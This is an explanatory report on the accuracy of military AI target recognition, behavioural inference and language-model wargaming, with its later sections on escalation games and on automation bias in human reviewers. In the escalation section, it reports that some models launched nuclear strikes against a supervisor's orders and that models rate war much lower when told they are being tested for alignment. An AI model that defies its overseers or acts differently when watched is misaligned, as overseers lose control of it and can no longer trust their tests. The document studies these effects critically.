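During an operation, nobody has the correct answers to check the software against. One shortcut is to estimate its accuracy from its average confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows mathematically that, for radar detectors under distribution shift, this shortcut tends to overestimate performance. The size of the error depends closely on how far the detector's mix of "target" and "clutter" outputs has shifted. The paper proposes comparing that mix with the mix of labels in the training data. A large gap would warn an operator that something had changed, though the change could be in the real share of targets.

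### The Air Force test disclosed in 2021

The best-known example of confident error is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One first reported his account in 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first fed the program angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile, then switched to a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

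Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on automated recognition.

Simpson's disclosure gave no number of images and did not separate missed missiles from false alarms. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is unclear which of them worsened the result. Later accounts have also made the test sound more like combat than it was. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a 2026 article republished from Defense News, says the 25 per cent came from "real conditions", whereas the original report describes a trial with a second sensor.

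The original report also explains why better data are hard to get. A company developing driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians from more angles, but few people can photograph a Chinese or Russian missile launcher from all sides. Developers of target recognition systems therefore increasingly train on artificial images derived from real ones.

### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, began in 2017. Its most quoted accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in late February 2024 in a feature by Katrina Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of that feature, which describes an exercise in 2020. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message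 to a rocket launcher.

Manson gave The Wire China further figures after publishing a book on Maven in 2026. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier figure and describes the first combat trials, which used video from small reconnaissance drones in the Middle East.

| Conditions | Correct identifications | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, a week into the first combat trials | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
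| Philippines, after training on desert footage | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60% (human analysts: 84%) | *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Under 30% | *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* |

These figures probably do not measure the same task, so the table does not show a decline. They also combine missed targets with false alarms, which the firing rule treats very differently. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84 per cent figure for human analysts may therefore hold for one set of images but not for their work in general.

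Even 80 per cent accuracy did not make the early software usable. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes the first trials in Somalia, where the software assessed every frame of video separately. At 30 frames a second, it would lose an object in six frames each second. The boxes on the screen flickered, the software marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), Manson said that early algorithms mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. Later, an algorithm in Somalia detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, which won over some of the sceptics.

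In the Philippines, the objects were new and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help assess damage. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, report that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. Much of the new data came from the long column of Russian armour on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores recovered, although Manson stresses that this took time. The column was an unusually convenient source of data, because enemy tanks are seldom lined up on an open road.

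The Pentagon has tried to prepare sooner for a war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began collecting images of Chinese ships on a large scale, and the resulting software recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a small boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones meant to carry it.

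Officials told Manson that they would tolerate more errors at sea than in a city, which makes sense under the firing rule. If commercial ships have left a war zone, most of what remains is hostile, so p is higher. A wrong shot will usually hit water, so L is lower. The same recognition software is therefore more likely to satisfy the rule at sea.

### What has improved

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports on a US Army exercise in October 2021 in which a process that could take five hours took one hour with AI. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the Army's work on AI-enabled targeting, said accuracy also improved. Soldiers were working with the software, so these results do not show how it would perform alone.

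The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, has reported gains in speed and use, but these do not show that identifications are more often right. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that latency, the delay before the models return detections, had improved by 80 per cent in a year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that Maven has more than 20,000 active users and describes the agency's first attempt at common criteria for judging the accuracy and reliability of such models.

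Whitworth also explained why the task is harder than face recognition at an airport. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view, while an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image. The object's owner is also usually trying to hide it.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to footage of small drones. They gave detectors a single score combining how many objects they found with how many of their detections were correct. The score fell by 96 per cent between clear sky and the thickest fog, and much of the drop occurred in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images raised the score by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it lowered clear-sky accuracy by 9.1 per cent and did not prevent collapse in the thickest fog.

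In this test, the detector's confidence fell along with its detection rate. It mostly missed drones, so a weapon using it would tend to hold fire. The Air Force program made the opposite kind of error, perhaps because its images were clear but unfamiliar, while fog removes detail. This detector is meant for air defence, where a missed drone is usually the more serious error.

Camouflage is harder to study because so few images exist. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers 15 types of military vehicle with only 24 training images each. Its camouflage test uses 303 web photographs covering seven types. Six have a similar arrangement of barrel, turret, hull and tracks, so the main difficulty is telling the vehicles apart, and camouflage hides the distinguishing details. The seven include the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, and confusing the two could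 mean firing on a friendly tank.

Some tests do not measure whether a detector can tell military objects from civilian ones, the distinction that matters most in targeting. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) examines how well publicly available detectors transfer to military scenes, including small and partly hidden objects. It merges cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class, "vehicle", to allow comparison with civilian training data. That is reasonable for finding objects that a person will then examine, but a perfect score would not show that the detector could tell a bus from a tank.

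Researchers are also getting better at finding gaps in what a classifier can recognize. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses vision-language models, which can describe images in words, to search for groups of images on which a classifier keeps failing. It tries the method first on dog breeds, then on military vehicles because operational military data are of lower quality and cover far fewer environments. The method could help a force that buys a model and knows little about its training data.

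### Consistency in general-purpose models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test contains no military targets or enemy, and it includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. General-purpose models also don't do Maven's visual recognition. Manson told Bateman that the language models in Maven speed up other steps. The results are still useful because they measure whether a model that is right once will be right every time, which the military figures leave out.

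The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each (16 answers), the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 16 tries in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it kept getting wrong. Giving it four tries at a question raised its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent, so asking again would have been almost useless as a check.

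Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Using a rival company's model as a second check may therefore miss some errors that both models make.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors. More computing time for reasoning did little to help on visual tasks. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistent score on them from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

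Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, and the best models already beat a typical person on average accuracy. The models are also improving fast. On the visual questions, the consistent score of Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5 per cent in version 5.1 to 62.4 in version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2. At this rate, it would soon be wrong to say that AI cannot handle simple pictures, but these scores are for clear questions about images that nobody had designed to deceive.

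### Bias in images, labels and strike records

Bias can enter a recognition system before anyone labels an image, if the training images show some groups of people more than others. Maven's first training footage came from places where American drones were already flying, such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. A model trained on such footage has few examples of how people dress, travel or carry things elsewhere. Even within one country, drones that follow suspected fighters will record far more young men than old women or people on crutches.

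An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 90 per cent of the civilians in a test belong to a group that is common in the training images, and 10 per cent to a group that is rare. If the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second, its overall false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the same as in the earlier worked example. A commander who saw only the overall rate would not know that civilians in the smaller group were 16 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

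The labels bring in a different problem, because an annotator looking at a small figure on a screen can often judge sex, rough age and clothing but usually cannot see whether the person is a fighter. If annotators tend to label young men in a certain kind of dress as fighters, the model will learn to treat youth, sex and dress as evidence of fighting. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that such systems could single out members of an ethnic group or treat all civilian men as combatants.

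Labelling may also be careless. Maven's team first relied on volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results. Manson says the NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Hiring more annotators reduces random labelling errors more easily than it reduces shared bias. If three annotators each mislabel 20 per cent of images at random, taking the majority label cuts the error rate to about 10 per cent. But if all three assume that a young man near a checkpoint is a fighter, the majority label will be wrong as often as each of theirs, and their agreement will make it look more reliable.

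Past strikes can turn these assumptions into new data. Suppose a force kills 100 men and records them all as fighters, although only 60 were. If engineers use these records both to train and to test a model, a model that reproduces every label will score 100 per cent but be right about only 60 of the men. The test cannot reveal the error because it uses the same wrong labels. The force will next strike people who resemble the 100, and their deaths will add more records of the same kind. It will learn much less about people the software never flags.

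In a related example, Viveros Álvarez says that a system might start to treat all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets if fighters misuse one. Artificial training images could show more kinds of people, but Viveros Álvarez points out that they are often inaccurate, and models increasingly train on images that other models produced.

The size of these effects in fielded systems is unknown. Viveros Álvarez describes mechanisms but gives no error rates by group, and adds that armed forces often keep their training data secret. Measuring the bias would require test images of people from each group whose status someone had established without using those images. Engineers can, however, run the same test on software a thousand times with different clothing or skin colour and record what changes, which they could not do with a soldier, who would tire.

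### Combat footage and better sensors

Data from war are becoming less scarce. Since 2022, Ukraine has built large labelled sets of combat footage, which show vehicles in mud, smoke and snow, often damaged or partly hidden. This footage addresses the failures that Maven's algorithms showed in early 2022, and it would be hard to reproduce on a test range.

The footage still has gaps. It mostly shows vehicles that someone found, so the best-hidden ones are missing. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. Low-flying drones also film vehicles from different angles than satellites do, and footage of Ukrainian fields is of limited use for recognising ships near Taiwan.

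In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, argues for moving faster. Pierson argues that computer vision is already mature enough to detect changes across wide areas and to follow vehicles and ships over time. The main obstacles, in Pierson's view, are institutional. Classification rules keep images from the developers who need them, analysts prefer to check everything by hand, and approval processes freeze models when they should be learning. Pierson also says that newer general-purpose vision models need fewer hand-labelled examples, and that institutions often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts.

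The argument for using computer vision is strong for searching and alerting, since no workforce could look through all the images that sensors now produce. Pierson is more cautious about targeting. Analysts may only need to know that an object is a tank, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Labels of that quality are hard to obtain and maintain while adversaries modify their equipment, and models trained on fixed data may quickly become obsolete. Computer vision could therefore be too immature to fire a weapon even if it can already direct an analyst's attention.

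Better sensors help because they supply information that software cannot recover from a poor picture. Radar works through darkness and cloud, and several cameras are less likely than one to lose a ship behind a drop of spray. Whitworth wanted overlapping sources before making an identification, and described at least three tests of models that combine images with text and other data. A second sensor helps less if the enemy can fool both, for example with multispectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor at once.

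None of this helps when the information about a target is wrong, as with the outdated database entry that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy's nets and branches cause missed targets, and its decoys waste ammunition. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones does the most harm to bystanders, because an attacker who learns of the trick may lower the threshold for firing on real tractors and buses.

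Some deceptions exploit a classifier's arithmetic. Suppose an attacker alters 10,000 pixels of an image, and each change reduces the difference between the "troop carrier" and "tractor" scores by 0.0005. Together the changes reduce it by 5, from 2.75 to −2.25, and confidence in "troop carrier" drops from 94 to about 10 per cent, though a person might notice no change in the picture. The method also works in reverse, and Viveros Álvarez warns that such inputs could make civilian infrastructure register as a military objective.

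This is harder on a battlefield than on a computer, because the attacker needs to know something about the model and a painted pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. Simpler methods may be enough, since the Air Force program failed on unfamiliar views without anyone trying to deceive it.

Laboratory tests usually report an average over a fixed set of images, whereas an enemy can search for the worst case. Suppose a classifier scores 98 per cent by recognising a vehicle in 98 out of 100 arrangements of paint, netting and position. An enemy that discovers one of the two arrangements that fail can use it for every vehicle, and accuracy then falls towards zero. Kelly and colleagues found errors of this exploitable kind, since the best model repeatedly failed on the same questions.

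More testing in advance can make a weapon's failures harder to see if the tests cover only one environment. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many environments but tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment improves its performance in Europe but may worsen it in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images. They add that such failures can be hard to detect because nobody can fully inspect how the model reaches its decisions. They also worry that governments unsure how their weapons will perform may look for a conflict in which to test them.

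Adapting also hinders the enemy. A tank under netting is safer but cannot easily advance, and Matviyuk expects automatic targeting to work in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". That would help defend a border or a strait. But Manson's account of Ukraine suggests that algorithms are least likely to fit the terrain and the enemy's equipment in the opening days of a war, when such an offensive might come. By the time the software has been trained to recognise the attacking vehicles, the surviving ones may be under cover.

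## Tests of how well machines read human behaviour

People are harder to classify than objects such as tanks. A tank remains a tank when it is hidden under netting, and a classifier that misses it has failed to recognise an object. Whether an attacker may lawfully shoot a person depends on what that person is doing and intends to do, and no sensor detects intent directly.

### Why a fighter is harder to recognise than a tank

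Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by a British non-profit organisation, sets out the legal rules. An attacker may not target civilians except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Fighters are protected once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which means that they have fallen into enemy hands, are defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

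A person can become a lawful target, or stop being one, with little or no change in appearance. So software has to rely on proxies, measurable signs that tend to accompany hostile intent, such as driving fast towards a checkpoint, phoning a known fighter or carrying a rifle.

Suppose a drone watches 1,000 men, 20 of them fighters, and its software recognises rifles without error. If 90 per cent of the fighters carry rifles, and 5 per cent of the other men carry them to guard their herds, the software will find 67 armed men, of whom 18 are fighters. An armed man then has a 27 per cent chance of being a fighter, the same figure as for the alarms in the earlier worked example. A better camera would not raise this figure, because the software already recognises every rifle correctly.

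The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues in a position paper that autonomous weapons strike when sensor readings match a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will hit. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the objection that such weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues that separate civilians from fighters, or active fighters from those who are surrendering or wounded. Enemy fighters can also change the cues. Once they learn that phone calls mark them as targets, they can leave their phones at home or give them to somebody else.

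### Inferring membership of an armed group

A "pattern of life" is a record of where a person goes, whom they meet and whom they call. Some models use such records, often from phones, to score how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. To check the scores, testers would have to establish whether each person was a member from evidence the model never used, such as captured membership lists or interviews with prisoners. No armed force appears to have published such a test.

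The best-documented case is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program revealed by leaked documents in 2015. According to Ars Technica, it used phone metadata (records of calls and locations, without the conversations) to rate how likely each of 55 million people in Pakistan was to be a terrorist. ZME Science reports that the leaked slides put its false-positive rate between 0.008 and 0.18 per cent.

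At those rates, the program would put between 4,400 and 99,000 innocent people on its list. If 2,000 of the 55 million were terrorists and the program found half of them, a person on the list would have a 1 to 19 per cent chance of being a terrorist.

The true error rates may also have been higher. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound. The concern is that the agency may have tested the model on the same records used to train it, which makes almost any model look good. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, such methods are reliable only after training on many known examples, and there are few confirmed terrorists. A high score did not have to lead to a strike, though, because analysts could investigate the person first. Israel's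 Lavender system later scored people in Gaza.

Even a correct score may lead to a strike on the wrong person. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, which explains terms from leaked documents about American drone operations, says that most of the strikes were aimed at phones located through their SIM cards. If a suspect lends his phone to a cousin, the strike could hit the cousin instead. In one set of strikes, almost nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets, though that figure includes people near a correctly identified target as well as people who were misidentified.

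People have made serious mistakes when drawing the same inferences without a model. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* describes "signature strikes", in which American forces killed people based on patterns of behaviour, without knowing their names. These reportedly may have made up the majority of strikes. In Kabul in August 2021, three days after a bomb killed 13 American service members, drone operators followed a white car for about eight hours and saw its driver loading containers of water, which they mistook for explosives. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

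A model might do better than operators under that kind of pressure. It doesn't tire, and it could compare the driver's route with thousands of ordinary working days in Kabul. Establishing this would require testing people and software on the same cases, with answers that have been independently confirmed.

### Recognising surrender and injury

A model that recognises surrender would use video, infrared images or sound to classify a person as fighting, surrendering or incapacitated. Researchers could test it by filming volunteers acting out each state at different distances, in smoke and darkness, with some playing fighters who feign surrender or incapacity. They could also use combat footage, if they knew what happened to the people in it. No public test of a weapon's ability to do this seems to exist.

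The cues are hard to read even for a person at close range. Raised hands are a common sign of surrender, but a man with a broken arm cannot raise both. A motionless person may be unconscious, asleep or waiting in ambush. An infrared camera can show that the body is warm, but not which of these is true.

A test would also have to report errors separately for each state, such as fighting or surrendering. If 10 out of 1,000 fighters in the footage are surrendering, a program that labels everyone "fighting" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every surrender. Engineers could set the program to recognise surrender on weaker evidence, but the enemy might then fake surrender to approach safely. The firing rule applies here too, with L as the harm of killing someone who has surrendered and M as the harm of sparing someone who is still fighting.

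*Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article on surrender to autonomous weapons, considers several ways around the weapons' inability to recognise surrender, including surrender beacons and confining the weapons to particular domains. It also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A missile that arrives seconds after launch gives its targets almost no opportunity to surrender, so its inability to recognise surrender adds little to the harm. The same inability matters much more in a drone that circles for hours, because its targets have plenty of time to surrender.

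*A next generation protective emblem* proposes an updated version of the red cross that machines could detect at several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Machines can read a signal far more easily than a gesture, so this is a promising way to protect hospitals and ambulances. It helps less with a soldier trying to surrender in a trench without a beacon. Software might also wrongly treat the lack of an emblem as a sign of hostility, since most civilians would never have one.

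### Predicting how an opponent will respond

A headquarters might give a language model a written account of a crisis and the enemy's past moves, then ask how the enemy would respond to a naval blockade. The model would return a predicted action, perhaps with a level of confidence. Staff could easily record the forecast and compare it with what the enemy does, but major crises are rare, and nobody finds out how the enemy would have responded to a move that was never made. There appears to be no public test of a model forecasting a real adversary's decisions during a war, so the evidence comes from games.

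In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each player wrote an assessment, forecast its opponent's next action and chose its own without seeing the opponent's choice. Payne gave every action a score, hidden from the models, that rose to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

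Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but an average error can hide important mistakes. Major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear posturing starts at 125, so a forecast could be off by only 45 points and still miss the move to nuclear threats.

The worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal a real strike, but its forecast was still too mild. The models described the danger correctly but predicted that the opponent would go on as before. A human enemy could exploit this by behaving predictably until the decisive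 moment.

Payne's players were all models, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with teams of students in four exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefing material and lists of actions as the students. In the first round, Gemini and Claude matched the students' choices most often, 54 and 53 per cent of the time, and Grok least often, 25 per cent of the time. Each list had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

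In the second round, the models' agreement with the students fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. The models matched opening moves fairly well, but not the choices people made once events had begun to diverge. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers asked them for the best action, not what students would do. The researchers also did not report how often two student teams facing the same choice would have agreed.

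In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams, with 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let an AI weapon do the targeting more often than the experts did, and all three models more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon.

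This is a success at predicting groups, but an adversary is usually an individual leader with a particular temperament. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate teams of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated discussions also had what they call a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement found in real teams. Newer models may be better at playing a character, but a headquarters would need to test that before using one to simulate an enemy commander.

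### How aggressively language models play

Researchers have also used crisis games to measure how readily models escalate. This work began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which eight copies of one model each governed an imaginary nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each of five models from each of three starting situations, and no model showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any of the situations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results for 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not eliminate escalation, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

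In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of the game. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 invented scenarios. About half the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times.

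| Study | Models | Amount of play | Nuclear choices | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 | 120 games | 0–0.21% of actions | None |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4-Base, without safety training | 30 games | About 7% of actions | None |
| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | Nuclear weapons used in 95% of games | None |
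| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 | About 380,000 answers | Threat or use in 8–23% of escalation answers; use in under 2% | None |

Payne found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, while Jensen and colleagues found it in 2 per cent of decisions, although both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from this difference in what they counted. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, so if every decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it.

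The rules of the game probably explain much of the rest. In Payne's simulation, whichever side escalates further on a turn gains territory, and enough territory wins the game. Payne was struck that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but under these rules a concession usually meant losing territory. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change.

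All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. Gemini chose it once.

### Why these games say little about weapons

Models' behaviour in such games depends heavily on details that should not matter. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts, a model's five answers to the same question all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models picked nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though real differences in doctrine may explain part of this gap. Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

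Telling a model that it is being tested also changes the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, collecting 12,800 ratings. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's score. The models gave less weight to the chance of winning, but overall they did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. A low score from a model that has been told it is being tested is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in use.

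Changes like these can also make models more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that had little safety training. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, reduced the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The results show that the escalation was not a fixed trait, but they also suggest that a different instruction could increase aggression. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals.

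People can also be more aggressive than an AI. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human team and an AI each advised the United States in a crisis over Taiwan, while staff members played China. The humans repeatedly escalated, whereas the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single exercise, and the institute still had concerns about the AI's reliability.

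Küsters and Conradie accept that simulation results may not carry over to real operations, but conclude that general-purpose models do not automatically show restraint when the stakes are high. That conclusion is fair, but the stronger claim that AI is inherently aggressive does not fit the low rate of nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' answers or the defensive play over Taiwan.

These games mostly tested judgment, because the models received a written list of facts and had to decide what to do about them. When a drone observes a man in a field, its orders are settled, but it is uncertain whether he is a farmer or a fighter. How often a model escalated in a game therefore doesn't show how well it would identify targets.

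The games are more informative about software that simulates an enemy for planners. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data on language models, not on the people who would run a real crisis. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a simulated enemy would tend to be more warlike than the real one, and planners who trusted the simulation might strike first to prevent an attack that the real enemy did not intend.

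## Experiments on people who check the machine

If a person must approve each strike, a machine's mistakes do harm only when that person fails to catch them. In the worked example, the reviewer had to stop 47 of 49 false alarms, about 96 per cent, without rejecting any of the 18 correct alarms. Several experiments have measured how people respond to advice about whom to shoot or bomb. In those that give enough detail to estimate what share of the machine's errors people caught, the estimated share ranges from about a third to about three-quarters.

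### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a person's control over a system. The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that the software has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a real troop carrier because the software raised no alarm.

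Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject advice they should have accepted. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

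Distrust corrects automation bias only if it is selective. A reviewer who decided each of the 67 alarms by coin toss would stop about half of the false ones and half of the correct ones, so an approved alarm would still have only a 27 per cent chance of marking a true target.

Haste and heavy workloads make people more likely to accept bad advice. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who must choose quickly from a drone's list of targets and overlooks a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat. People are also more likely to accept bad advice from a machine with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the machine may therefore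 make people worse at checking it.

In an experiment described in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody chose person C unaided, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had picked C, and many justified the choice by saying that AI does not make mistakes. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a target-marking task in which participants distrusted the software most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is. They trusted it more when it reported that it had "marked" the target, and the paper suggests that the wording may be the reason.

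Experience has mixed effects. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten harder ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at it. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether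 the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. The rate was higher when the adviser disagreed with them, because few people change an answer that the adviser shares. If the adviser disagreed half of the time and nearly all of the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answer in almost half of the disagreements.

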